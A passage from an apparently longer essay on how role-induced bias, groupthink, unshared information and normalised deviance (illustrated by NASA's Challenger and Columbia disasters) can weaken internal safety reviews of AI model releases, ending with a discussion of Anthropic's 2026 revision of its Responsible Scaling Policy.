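Experience doesn't seem to remove the bias. Babcock and Loewenstein also found it in a field study of negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Babcock and colleagues point out that a lawyer could learn from experience only by going to trial repeatedly and getting worse judgments than expected, and even then might blame the judges. Because trials end in a ruling, lawyers probably get more of this feedback than AI evaluators do.

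According to the Skeptic's Dictionary, which cites West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012), most cognitive biases weaken as cognitive sophistication increases. But West and colleagues found that the bias blind spot did not. People who did better on tests of cognitive ability were no better at recognising that they were as prone to bias as others.

Dan Kahan and colleagues suggested that skill could even make motivated reasoning worse. They gave people a table of results that was easy to misread and told them it was about either a skin cream or a ban on carrying concealed handguns. People who were good with numbers read the skin-cream table more accurately. With the gun table, they did better mainly when the correct reading suited their politics, so the political divide was widest among the most numerate. Later replications have had mixed results, and Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no link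 between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US sample. It would therefore be wrong to assume that the most skilled reviewers are the most biased. But a skilled reviewer can still fail to look for faults in a welcome result, as Mahoney's specialists did when they missed the typing error.

Lawyers and law students are prone to self-serving judgements of fairness when they represent a side, according to earlier research cited by Stark and Milyavsky, even though law students learn to argue both sides of a question. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, tested how quickly this kind of bias develops. He had 391 students at two leading law schools act out a Supreme Court argument about insider trading, randomly assigning each to be the government's lawyer, the defendant's lawyer or a judge. Afterwards, the students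 predicted who would win. About 50% of the government's lawyers expected the government to win, compared with 20% of the defendant's lawyers and 40% of the judges. Most of the students had been given their role no more than 40 minutes earlier.

Spamann reminded some students to answer as "a neutral, sober observer" and detected no effect, though his sample was too small to rule one out. He also notes that the 30-percentage-point gap is consistent with 70% of the students being unbiased. So even if a company's staff as a group lean towards release, a particular reviewer may not.

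These students gained nothing if the side they had represented won. Spamann prefers the term "role-induced bias" to "motivated reasoning", because other research has found that the bias persists after people give up the role and no longer have a reason to favour that side. Engel and Glöckner (2014), in *Role Induced Bias in Court*, studied the same problem in people who prepared a criminal case for the prosecution or the defence. An evaluator who has spent months arguing that a model is safe may also keep believing it for reasons unrelated to money, and taking away the evaluator's share options would not remove that bias.

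### Three colleagues and one threshold decision

Suppose three colleagues review the hypothetical team's decision to discard five faulty tasks, which brought its model's score just below the threshold.

A colleague on the same team knows the tasks well and can quickly confirm that all five were faulty. But she also wants the launch to go ahead and already thinks the model is below the threshold, so she has little reason to ask about the 48 failed tasks that nobody inspected. She would be more useful if the team asked her to mark faulty tasks before she knew which ones the model had solved. She would still want a low score, but she wouldn't know which discards would lower it. In the lawsuit experiment, people who read the file before learning which side they were on showed no bias.

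A colleague on another team has the same share options but did not write the assessment. That distance should help if she doubts the conclusion, but she may not, since a delay would affect her shares too. The strength of this incentive probably depends on the amounts. Postponing one model might hardly change the value of her shares, and a serious accident could reduce it far more. She may also want the release for other reasons, such as pride in the company. Writing down her own estimate before seeing the team's would help, because any difference would give her something to investigate.

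A colleague whose job is to find faults is the most likely to ask about the 48 tasks. Spamann's experiment suggests that the job alone could make her lean against the team, even without a bonus for each fault. She would probably also raise some bad objections, as Trouche's participants did when they rejected good arguments, but the company can check these. If she says that some of the 48 tasks are flawed, the team can inspect them, and her reasons for asking don't affect what it finds. A claim that the team avoided those tasks because it wanted a low score is harder to check, and she may believe it too readily because she disagrees with the team. She may also own shares. The students in Spamann's experiment had a role but no stake in the outcome, so their results don't show whether her role or her shares would influence her more.

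### What the experiments leave untested

The logic problems had right answers that a careful reader could recognise. Some safety questions, such as whether AI has doubled the pace of research, have no such answer, so a reviewer may have nothing definite to show the author. Still, a professional reviewer might check better than Trouche's participants, who earned 70 cents for about ten minutes' work, because she has more time, can question the author and has a reputation to protect. But she has to go on working with the author, and may keep a doubt to herself when the rest of the group seems satisfied.

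The largest gap is that none of these experiments measured how often people catch a biased argument for a conclusion they also want. Pronin's pairs had opposite results, Babcock's pairs were opponents, and Trouche's participants thought they disagreed with the arguments they were judging. It is reasonable to expect people to catch fewer biased arguments when they share the motive, but this is inferred from how people treat conclusions they agree with.

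A company could test this on its own reviewers by planting errors in old assessments. Suppose it prepares 40 assessments with one error in each. In 20, the error makes the model look safer, in the other 20 it makes the model look more dangerous, and the two kinds are equally hard to spot. If reviewers catch 16 of the errors that exaggerate the danger but only 8 of those that understate it, they are checking unwelcome results more closely. The company could then give the same assessments to people with similar expertise and beliefs about the models, but no shares in the company and no stake in the launch. If these people missed the reassuring errors just as often, prior belief would be a better explanation than the wish to release the model. If they caught both kinds equally well, the employees' stake would be the more likely cause.

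## Groupthink and unspoken doubts among reviewers

A reviewer who notices a problem may still not mention it. In 1961 the historian Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser to President Kennedy, wrote a memorandum strongly opposing a CIA plan to land a brigade of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs. But when Kennedy's advisers met to discuss the plan, he raised only "a few timid questions". The invasion failed, and Schlesinger later reproached himself for his silence.

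In *Groupthink*, the psychologist Irving Janis studied this decision along with other failures of American policy. He argued that a wish to stay united had weakened the judgement of Kennedy's advisers. He rejected stupidity as an explanation because the advisers were unusually able.

### Janis's theory

Groupthink is Janis's name for a close group's drive for agreement that suppresses doubts and alternatives. In his 1972 definition, members' "strivings for unanimity override their motivation to realistically appraise alternative courses of action" (quoted in Aldag and Fuller, *Beyond Fiasco*, 1993).

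By 1982 Janis had set out the conditions in which he expected groupthink. The group has to be fairly cohesive, though many cohesive groups avoid it. The risk is higher if the group is cut off from outsiders, its leader pushes a view, it has no methodical way of reaching decisions, or its members share a background and ideology. Stress also raises the risk, especially when members see little hope of finding a better solution than the leader's or have lost confidence after recent failures.

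At the Bay of Pigs meetings, Kennedy let the CIA's representatives answer each doubt as soon as someone raised it, without asking whether anyone else shared it. At the crucial meeting he asked the members for their votes one by one but left out Schlesinger, whose misgivings he knew about. His brother Robert, the attorney general, had told Schlesinger that the president's mind was made up and that he should not push the matter. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, knew of strong objections from three officials outside the group but did not pass them on. The advisers seemed to agree, but even Kennedy, Rusk and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had very different assumptions about the plan.

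Janis used the term "mindguards" for people who, like Rusk, shield a group from unwelcome information. His other seven symptoms of groupthink are self-censorship, pressure on dissenters, an illusion of unanimity, an illusion of invulnerability, shared excuses for ignoring warnings, unquestioning belief in the group's morality, and stereotyped views of its opponents.

He predicted that a group with these symptoms would make seven mistakes. It would consider too few options and too few of its own objectives. It would not re-examine its preferred choice when new risks appeared, or reconsider options it had rejected. It would search poorly for information, favour whatever supported its plan, and make no plans in case its choice failed. None of Kennedy's advisers, for example, questioned the CIA's assumption that obsolete bombers could destroy Castro's air force in a surprise attack.

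A group can also tolerate dissenters without taking them seriously. The historian James Thomson, who observed President Johnson's advisers during the Vietnam War, reported that they accepted doubters who kept their doubts from outsiders and did not challenge the group's basic assumptions. Johnson greeted one such adviser, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". A safety reviewer at an AI company could end up in a similar position, free to ask for one more test but not to question whether the tests can justify a release.

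### Wanting agreement and wanting an answer

In groupthink, people want to agree with one another, whereas in the motivated reasoning described so far they want a particular answer. Suppose the head of a review group opens a meeting by saying that a new model is too dangerous to release. Members who want to agree with her may talk themselves into it, even though a delay will cost their company money. If she had called the model safe, they might have agreed just as readily.

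If most of the group hopes to release the model, a member who wants to fit in and a member who wants the launch will both lean towards approval, so reviewers can't tell from a unanimous vote which wish led to it. Comparing meetings in which the leader spoke first with meetings in which she held back her opinion would help, if the company's interest in release was the same in both.

### How the theory has fared

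The theory of groupthink became famous without much testing. Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies of it. These rarely found the full pattern that Janis described, and few of the experiments found that groupthink conditions led to worse decisions.

Much of the support for groupthink came from histories of decisions that went badly. Aldag and Fuller point out that people who know a decision failed tend to infer that the process behind it was poor. Janis also compared the failures he studied with two successes, the Marshall Plan and the Cuban missile crisis, but he knew those outcomes too. Clark McCauley later argued that Kennedy's advisers showed groupthink even in the missile crisis, because they quickly settled on a military response and only then carefully considered what form it should take.

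Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, reviewed 11 laboratory studies and found little support for Janis's view that cohesion is essential to groupthink. In one of them, by Carrie Leana, members of less cohesive groups censored themselves more than members of cohesive ones, and two other studies found the same. A separate analysis of nine experiments found no overall relationship between cohesion and the quality of decisions, though cohesion based on personal liking may do harm in large groups. So a company has no good reason to assume that a friendly safety team is hiding its doubts. People may find it easier to object in front of colleagues they know well.

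The evidence about leaders is better. In several experiments, groups with directive leaders discussed fewer solutions or mentioned fewer facts. Aldag and Fuller object that this is true almost by definition, since a leader who cuts discussion short will get less of it. But Leana also found that groups tended to accept a directive leader's solution while their members privately agreed with it less, which doesn't follow from the definition.

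Researchers disagree about whether people in a groupthink decision are actually convinced. Janis thought that members of close groups mostly persuaded themselves, without any conscious fear of punishment. McCauley reanalysed the historical cases and concluded that in two of six groupthink decisions, including the Bay of Pigs, people had gone along in public without being convinced. Reviewers who do this still have doubts they could report, unlike those who have persuaded themselves.

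Esser counts ten well-documented cases of groupthink, including the Challenger launch. But researchers still disagree about what the word covers. Aldag later recalled in The Psychologist that he and Fuller had identified at least four views of its meaning. For someone judging a safety review, deciding whether it showed groupthink is less useful than finding out whether the leader announced a preference early and whether anyone had a doubt they didn't voice.

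### Facts that only one member has

Groups can also overlook important information even when nobody suppresses it. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) had groups of four students choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C each had four good and four bad.

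In some groups, every member read everything. In the others, each member read all of candidate A's bad points but only two of his eight good ones, and each person's two were different. Together the members had all eight, so they could have discovered that A was the best candidate by sharing what they knew. The researchers had warned everyone that other members might have different information.

| What members had read | Members preferring A before discussion | Members preferring A afterwards | Groups choosing A |
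|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 67% | 85% | 83% of 18 |
| Part, favouring B | 25% | 20% | 24% of 21 |
| Part, with two members' facts favouring B and two members' favouring C | 21% | 17% | 12% of 17 |

Discussion should have helped A most in the groups with divided information, but his support in those groups fell slightly. Members left remembering more good points about the winning candidate, most of which they had all known before the discussion. Splitting the group between B and C didn't help A either. Only seven of the 38 groups with divided information chose him, and each of those happened to start with at least two members who favoured him.

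In 25 of the study's 56 groups, three members initially favoured the same candidate and the fourth preferred someone else. None of these groups chose the fourth member's candidate, although in some of them the majority was right.

The students had nothing to gain from any candidate, so a wish for a particular result can't easily explain what happened. But they had to rely on memory, because the researchers had collected the descriptions before the discussion. A safety team that can consult its documents during the discussion might do better.

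Later research confirmed the basic finding. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies of this kind and found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the right answer when the decisive information was divided among members than when everyone had all of it. Groups also mentioned more of the information everyone had than of the information only some members had, by two standard deviations, a very large difference. Winquist and Larson's *Information pooling* (1998) reported an experiment in which the quality of a group's decision depended only on how much of the information not everyone had was discussed. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch's *Information Sharing and Team Performance* combined 72 studies, covering 4,795 groups, and found that teams that shared more information performed better.

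However, getting people to mention a fact doesn't guarantee that the group will use it. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt designed an experiment to rule out failures of group discussion, and some groups still missed the best option. Members may have formed a preference and then discounted new facts against it, much as people do when they reason alone.

### One engineer with a worrying result

Suppose six reviewers meet to decide whether a model's hacking ability is below a capability threshold. All six know that the model failed the standard tests. One engineer also gave it more time on one of the tasks, and it broke into the target network once.

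If each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it, a fact that all six know will come up about 88% of the time (1 − 0.7⁶). The engineer's result, which only she knows, will come up only 30% of the time. She may assume that the others have seen it, or think that one success was luck and not worth delaying the meeting for. If the head of the group has already called the model safe, she has another reason not to mention it.

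The problem is worse when several people each have part of the evidence. Suppose four reviewers have each seen a different worrying result. Before seeing it, each thought there was a 5% chance that the model had the dangerous ability, which is odds of 1 to 19. Each result is three times as likely if the model has the ability as if it doesn't. One result raises the odds to 3 to 19, or about 14%. If the results are independent, all four together raise them to 81 to 19, or 81%.

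Each of the four could sensibly decide that a 14% chance was too low to speak up about. If the head of the group asked only for their estimates and averaged them, she would get 14%. She would have to ask what each had seen to find out that the model was probably dangerous.

Colleagues may be better than strangers at bringing out information that only one of them has. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave three-person groups a crime to solve. Groups that included people who already knew one another were the most likely to identify the culprit when the critical clues were divided among the members, but groups of strangers did best when everyone had all the clues. The researchers concluded that acquaintances pooled their information, while strangers combined their separate opinions. A review team that works together every day may therefore bring out the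 engineer's result sooner than a panel of outsiders meeting for the first time.

### Appointed critics and sincere dissenters

Janis recommended that at least one member of a group act as devil's advocate, arguing against the majority's position whatever that member thinks. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of laboratory studies found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than relying on an expert's recommendation that nobody had been asked to criticise.

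A sincere dissenter seems to help a group more than a devil's advocate does. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) compared groups in which one member really held a minority view with groups that used one of three versions of a devil's advocate. The groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions. One likely reason is that people can dismiss an objection more easily when they know the person making it is playing a part.

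An appointed critic can also draw only on what he or she already knows. In the hacking review, a devil's advocate could argue that the standard tests were too short, but wouldn't know the model had succeeded when given more time. The advocate could most usefully ask whether anyone had run a longer test. Some structured debates do bring out more information. Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues found in *Information sampling and group decision making* that groups following an advocacy procedure discussed more of both their shared and their unshared information than groups that talked freely.

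A company can make it easier for a sincere dissenter to speak, though it can't appoint one. The engineer is more likely to mention her result if the head of the group offers no opinion and asks each member for evidence against release. A second person who has repeated the longer test would also help, since lone dissenters fared badly in Stasser and Titus's experiment. Even with these measures, delaying a launch could still hurt the engineer's career.

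### Written answers before the meeting

A company can also ask reviewers to write down their views before they hear anyone else's. *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively*, a summary of the research, reports that people who try to recall relevant information before a meeting are more likely to mention facts that only they know.

Having reviewers write down their views is not enough if the rest of the group never sees them. Stasser and Titus's students privately recorded their preferences before the discussion and listed everything they could remember about each candidate. The researchers kept these papers, and most of the groups with divided information still chose the wrong candidate. Schlesinger's memorandum reached Kennedy and Rusk, but the group as a whole did not discuss his objections.

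Reviewers would probably do better if each sent a coordinator every result that counts against release, with an estimate of the risk. The coordinator could then circulate the results without names, and the group could go through them before anyone stated a preference. Anthropic's internal reviewers already comment in writing, but on a draft, so they read the author's argument before writing down their own.

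Making people answer for a decision may also help. In a 1991 experiment that Esser describes, groups whose members expected to be held accountable found it harder to agree, and made better and less risky decisions. A follow-up found similar effects on discussions in groups of men, but not in groups of women.

Janis thought the Cuban missile crisis showed that a group could correct itself. Kennedy relied on essentially the same advisers as at the Bay of Pigs but changed how they worked, and they handled the second crisis much better. This is encouraging for internal review because it suggests that new procedures can be enough without new people. But it is only one comparison, and these advisers had just had a humiliating failure. Janis complained that executives changed their procedures only when they needed to avoid repeating serious errors. He also admitted that inviting objections could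 prolong a debate when a crisis required a quick decision.

Private answers can also help a company work out what went wrong in a review. Suppose 20 reviewers unanimously approve a model, and five of them later report, in confidence, worrying results that no one mentioned during the review. Those five had information the review needed, and a better way of asking could have brought it out in time. If all 20 privately say they have no doubts, the model may be safe, or the reviewers may share a mistaken belief or a wish to release it. Asking them again is unlikely to show which.

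Someone from outside could ask staff about their doubts. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors of AI companies to be able to interview staff as well as see technical records. They point out that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. The engineer might tell an auditor about the longer test that she didn't mention to her colleagues, but the auditor would still depend on an insider having noticed the problem.

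## Normalised deviance and the slow change of standards

A worrying result can come up at meeting after meeting until it no longer worries anyone. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which an organisation gradually comes to accept what it once treated as a warning. Her main case, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), was NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986. The shuttle broke up 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people aboard died.

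### How a warning becomes the baseline

In Vaughan's account, the same sequence repeated before the accident. Engineers found a sign of danger, usually damage to a shuttle's boosters after a flight. NASA officially acknowledged the problem, its staff and contractors reviewed the evidence, and officials formally accepted the risk. Then the next shuttle flew. When it came back safely, the damage they had accepted became the standard for judging later flights, so slightly worse damage seemed like only a small change.

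This sequence can happen without anyone ignoring a warning. Vaughan's later essay *System Effects* explains why the warnings didn't alarm people. Some were mixed, because a flight with less damage or none often followed a bad one. Others seemed to come from freak conditions that nobody expected to see again. Once damage appeared on most flights, engineers took it as a sign that the machine was working as predicted.

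### The O-rings, from 1981 to 1985

Each of the shuttle's two booster rockets was a stack of steel segments. At each joint, a primary rubber O-ring and a back-up ring kept the burning gas inside. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986), neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings, so the original standard was that the rings should show no damage.

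| Flight | What inspectors found | What NASA did |
|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | 0.053 inches (1.3 mm) of erosion on a primary ring | Did not discuss it at the readiness review for the next flight |
| 41-B, February 1984 | Eroded primary rings in both boosters, one of them charred up to 0.050 inches deep | Flew again, "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion" |
| 51-C, January 1985 | Soot behind primary rings in both boosters, and the first heat damage to a back-up ring | Called it an "acceptable risk" |
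| 51-B, April 1985 | A primary ring in a nozzle joint that had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and a back-up ring that had lost 0.032 inches | Formally barred further launches, then waived the bar for each one |

After 41-B, Thiokol calculated that erosion could reach 0.090 inches at most. In a laboratory test, an O-ring with 0.095 inches cut away had still held the pressure. NASA's new standard allowed up to 0.090 inches of damage, with a margin of about 5%.

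The ring on 51-B eroded by almost twice the calculated maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, explained that the calculation applied only to rings that sealed, and that a leak test at too low a pressure had let through one that couldn't. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested that if the analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, the similar analysis for the joints between segments might be wrong too. Mulloy replied that those joints already had a leak test at a higher pressure.

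But the high-pressure test also blew holes in the putty that protected the rings from hot gas. After NASA first raised the test pressure for nozzle joints, the share of flights with nozzle-ring problems rose from 12% to 56%. After a second increase, it reached 88%. Thiokol and NASA both knew the test could add to the erosion, but they accepted this to be sure the rings would seal.

The mixed warnings that Vaughan describes appear in this record. The two flights before 51-C had no ring damage. The rings on 51-C were damaged, but it flew with them at 53°F (12°C), after what Thiokol called the worst temperature change in Florida's history, so the damage could pass for a freak event. Thiokol did report that cold made it easier for gas to get past the rings. In tests later that year, its engineers imitated the way a joint opens at ignition. A ring at 100°F stayed in contact with the metal, and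 one at 75°F lost contact for 2.4 seconds. A ring at 50°F still hadn't regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. Challenger's joints were at 31°F (−1°C) at launch.

### Structural secrecy

Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organisation's divisions and summaries keep the people responsible for overseeing a problem from seeing how serious it is, even if nobody hides anything. NASA's Flight Readiness Review was designed to be adversarial and open to all, but each of its four levels, from the contractor up to headquarters, depended on the analysis sent up by the level below.

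In February 1985, Mulloy took Thiokol's 18-page analysis of the damage on 51-C, which listed low temperature as a factor, to an intermediate review. Nine days later, headquarters received a single page that didn't mention temperature. It justified the risk by "limited exposure and redundancy", with redundancy meaning that the back-up ring would hold if the primary ring failed. NASA had officially stopped counting on this in December 1982, when it reclassified the joint as one where a single failure could destroy the shuttle, but several managers still thought the back-up would work in all but the worst cases.

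Someone at headquarters who read only that page would have had no reason to ask about cold weather. Four senior officials, including the head of the shuttle programme, had not known of Thiokol's worry about the cold. NASA's rules also required Marshall to tell the higher levels that it had barred launches after 51-B, but it did not.

Vaughan says that everyone at the agency knew about the O-ring problem and disagreed only about how serious it was, but the testimony doesn't entirely fit this. Milton Silveira, NASA's chief engineer, told the Commission that he would have insisted on a new design in 1982 if he had known that the back-up ring was unreliable, though he had an obvious reason to say so after the accident. In August 1985, however, headquarters received a briefing on the history of the erosion that the Rogers Commission considered detailed enough to require a repair before the next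 flight. The briefing recommended that flights continue, and they did. Structural secrecy is therefore a better explanation of why senior officials knew nothing about the effect of cold than of why they kept approving launches after August.

### Did managers overrule the engineers?

The rival reading is that managers under pressure to keep to a schedule knowingly risked the crew's lives. Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a summary of Vaughan's book, calls this a story of "amoral calculation" and describes how she tried to refute it.

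The best evidence for the rival reading comes from the evening before the launch. Make Tech Easier recounts that Thiokol's engineers recommended not launching below 12°C. After NASA's managers objected, Thiokol's managers asked to confer privately, then reversed the recommendation and approved the launch. Schedule pressure may also have mattered earlier. In March 1983, NASA waived its requirement for a dependable back-up seal less than a week before a launch. Two officials told the Commission that NASA did this so the shuttle could fly, but the official who signed the waiver denied it.

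Vaughan's strongest evidence is that engineers had been among those accepting the damage for years. Thiokol's own analysis in February 1985 concluded that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable". She also points out that NASA always stopped flights for problems that clearly threatened the shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct. The schedule therefore did not override everything, but this doesn't rule out motivated reasoning, which is most common where the evidence is ambiguous. Vaughan herself argues that in NASA's "culture of production", cost and deadlines had become ordinary parts of an engineering decision, and a problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate did not justify a delay. Both readings therefore accept that there was pressure, but they differ over whether the managers understood how great a risk they were taking.

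On the eve of the launch, the managers mistakenly compared only the flights on which heat had damaged the rings. Those flights had launched at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F and showed no pattern. When the undamaged flights are included, damage is more common in the cold. It occurred on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four at 63°F or below. If the seven damaged flights had fallen at random among the 24, the chance of their including all four of the coldest would be 7/24 × 6/23 × 5/22 × 4/21, or about 1 in 300. That figure somewhat overstates the case against cold, because those four flights had also undergone the high-pressure leak test.

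Neither NASA nor Thiokol had made the full comparison, although it would have given the engineers who wanted to delay some of their best evidence. This part of the failure looks like an honest error, because a wish to launch can't explain why those engineers left that evidence out.

The objectors had also adjusted to past flights. Their limit of 12°C was the temperature of 51-C, the coldest flight so far and one of the most badly damaged. Drift better explains how NASA came to fly with eroded seals and why the engineers chose that limit. But the rival explanation better fits the evening before the launch, when the managers heard a clear objection and overruled it. Psych Safety reports Vaughan's finding that nobody broke any rules, which is hard to reconcile with Marshall's failure to report the bar on launches.

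### The people who objected

Some insiders had seen the danger long before. Pressure tests in 1977 showed that the joint opened when it should have closed. That October, Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He then drafted two memoranda, which his branch chief signed in January 1978 and January 1979. In one of them he warned of "catastrophic failure". The Commission found no reply to either memorandum.

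In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, warned his vice-president that they could lose a flight and the launch pad. Another Thiokol engineer, Bob Ebeling, opened a report that October with the word "HELP!" He came to believe that the company should ship no more motors until it had solved the problem, but he told the Commission that he had unfortunately not said so to "the right people."

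Most of the colleagues who noticed the problem said so, but they could not change the decision. Groupthink is therefore at most part of the explanation, although Esser classifies the Challenger launch as an example of it.

The objectors who went furthest could compare the joint with something other than the last flight. Ray compared it with normal industry practice for O-rings. When he visited a manufacturer in 1979, its staff told him that the gap the rings had to close was larger than any they had dealt with. George Morefield, the chief engineer of another contractor, knew the Titan rocket, which had flown more than a thousand similar joints without a failure. In March 1984 he wrote to Mulloy that the shuttle's joint seemed more likely to fail than the Titan's. A reviewer's experience with similar equipment elsewhere may matter as much here as whether the reviewer is an insider.

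Reviewers can ask the right question and still back down. In 1980 a committee NASA had set up to check the whole shuttle asked for test firings of the boosters with the propellant at temperatures from 40°F to 90°F. NASA answered that its existing tests were enough, and the committee approved the boosters that September.

### What Feynman found in the records

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, the physicist and Commission member Richard Feynman compared estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew on a flight. Working engineers put it at about 1 in 100 and managers at about 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one. NASA lost two shuttles in the programme's 135 flights, or 1 in 67.5, according to *Reflections on safety*, a former spacecraft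 engineer's essay on the OECD's AI policy website.

Engineers weren't always realistic about risk. Those at the company that built the main engines put the odds of an engine failure at 1 in 10,000, and Marshall engineers put them at 1 in 300. An independent engineer who advised NASA thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable.

Feynman's main complaint was that officials treated each safe return as evidence that the risk was acceptable. The 24 flights before Challenger's last one were very weak evidence of this. If the true chance of losing a shuttle on each flight was 1 in 100, there was still a 79% chance of 24 safe flights (0.99²⁴). If it was 1 in 100,000, the managers' figure, 24 safe flights were almost certain. Someone who had thought the two figures equally likely before those flights should have given the managers' figure a probability of only about 56% after them.

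Feynman also objected to the way officials used the term "safety factor". The erosion on 51-C was about a third as deep as the cut that had made a ring fail in an experiment, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared it to a bridge with a crack a third of the way through a beam. The engineer never meant the beam to crack, so the crack shows that the design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing.

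Feynman looked at the main engines to find out whether only the boosters had this problem, and found that the rules for turbine blades had loosened in much the same way. At first, a part could fly for half as long as two samples had run without failing. Then inspectors found cracks in blades, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. The US aviation regulator counted a crack as a failure, and by that standard the limit would have been half of this, or about 690 seconds. NASA set the limit at 1,375. Officials defended it as cautious because one turbine had run for 3,800 seconds without a crack, and half of that was 1,900. They also argued that only a complete break should count as a failure, and no blade had yet broken.

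Feynman relied on interviews and on records that NASA already had. Insiders could have traced the same changes in standards by reading those records in order. But Feynman was investigating after an accident, when he had good reason to suspect that standards had slipped.

### Columbia

After Challenger, NASA replaced the managers responsible, began to record every anomaly, and opened all levels of the readiness review to engineers. But in February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth, killing seven more people. A piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank had damaged its wing during launch.

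Foam had struck shuttles many times before. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003) found that foam had come off the same part of the tank on 10% of the flights for which there was visible evidence. NASA had tolerated this "without sufficient engineering justification", the board wrote in another chapter. Once again an insider had doubts. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Investigators find ‘echoes’ of previous shuttle disaster* reports that before the break-up Linda Ham, a senior shuttle manager, had confided hers in an e-mail about NASA's rationale for flying before it had solved the foam problem.

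The board described the case as a recurrence of normalised deviance. This confirms Vaughan's theory less strongly than it seems to, because she largely wrote the chapter that makes the claim, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history. But the long record of foam strikes doesn't depend on her interpretation. Columbia also counts against Janis's hope, drawn from the Cuban missile crisis, that an organisation can cure itself by changing its procedures. NASA's new procedures had to last 17 years, compared with less than two for Kennedy's.

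### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy is a harder case because the company changed its standard in public and gave its reasons. The original 2023 policy required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0 dropped this requirement.

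Anthropic's main reason was that pausing alone while competitors continued could leave the world less safe. It also said its capability thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results weren't enough to show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such trials ended. One company might also be unable to achieve some of the safeguards planned for later models. RAND, a research organisation, has called its own highest security standard for AI models "currently not possible".

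Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. GovAI worried that Anthropic was now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the change to excuse weakening their own promises. It also thought that a company that really believed the argument from the race should campaign harder for regulation. But after a closer look, GovAI decided that honesty about the constraints was better than a promise the company wouldn't keep.

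Holden Karnofsky led the work on the new version. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he replied that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He conceded that readers could easily have taken the policy for a binding promise.

This differs from NASA's drift in two ways. NASA's standard changed without the organisation noticing, whereas Anthropic announced and explained its change. NASA also reasoned from risks it had survived, while Anthropic reasoned from a danger it said had not yet arisen, that rivals would press on without strong safeguards while it paused. Anthropic says it could have kept the old structure and defined the later safeguards loosely enough to meet easily, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. That would have been much closer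 to what NASA did, which was to keep the word "acceptable" while applying it to increasing damage.

But the pledge had already weakened in stages. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, allowed this if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In the announcement reproduced in *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic presented that version as "maintaining our commitment" not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. GovAI cites this escape clause as one reason it was less worried than others about the loss of the pledge in 2026. That change looks modest compared with the 2024 text, but it is much larger compared with the 2023 text.

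The new version also removed a threshold that Anthropic's models were approaching. Under the old policy, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic had to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. In the month it replaced the policy, Anthropic said it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had this ability. Version 3.0 kept only the higher threshold, for a model that could fit two years of progress into one.

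Changing a criterion after the results come in is one sign of motivated reasoning. An innocent explanation is also plausible, since a company may not discover that a threshold is badly defined until a model gets close to it. Dated drafts could help distinguish the two. If they showed that staff had proposed dropping the threshold a year earlier, when no model was near it, the motive would look less suspicious.

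A revision made openly, with reasons given, is not normalised deviance in Vaughan's sense, because people can see that the standard has moved and can dispute the reasons. It can still be mistaken or based on motivated reasoning. It could also be the start of normalised deviance, if staff and readers come to treat the new version as the baseline. Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. Someone who compared version 3.4 only with version 3.3 would find no sign that the company had ever promised to pause.

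### Going back to the original standard

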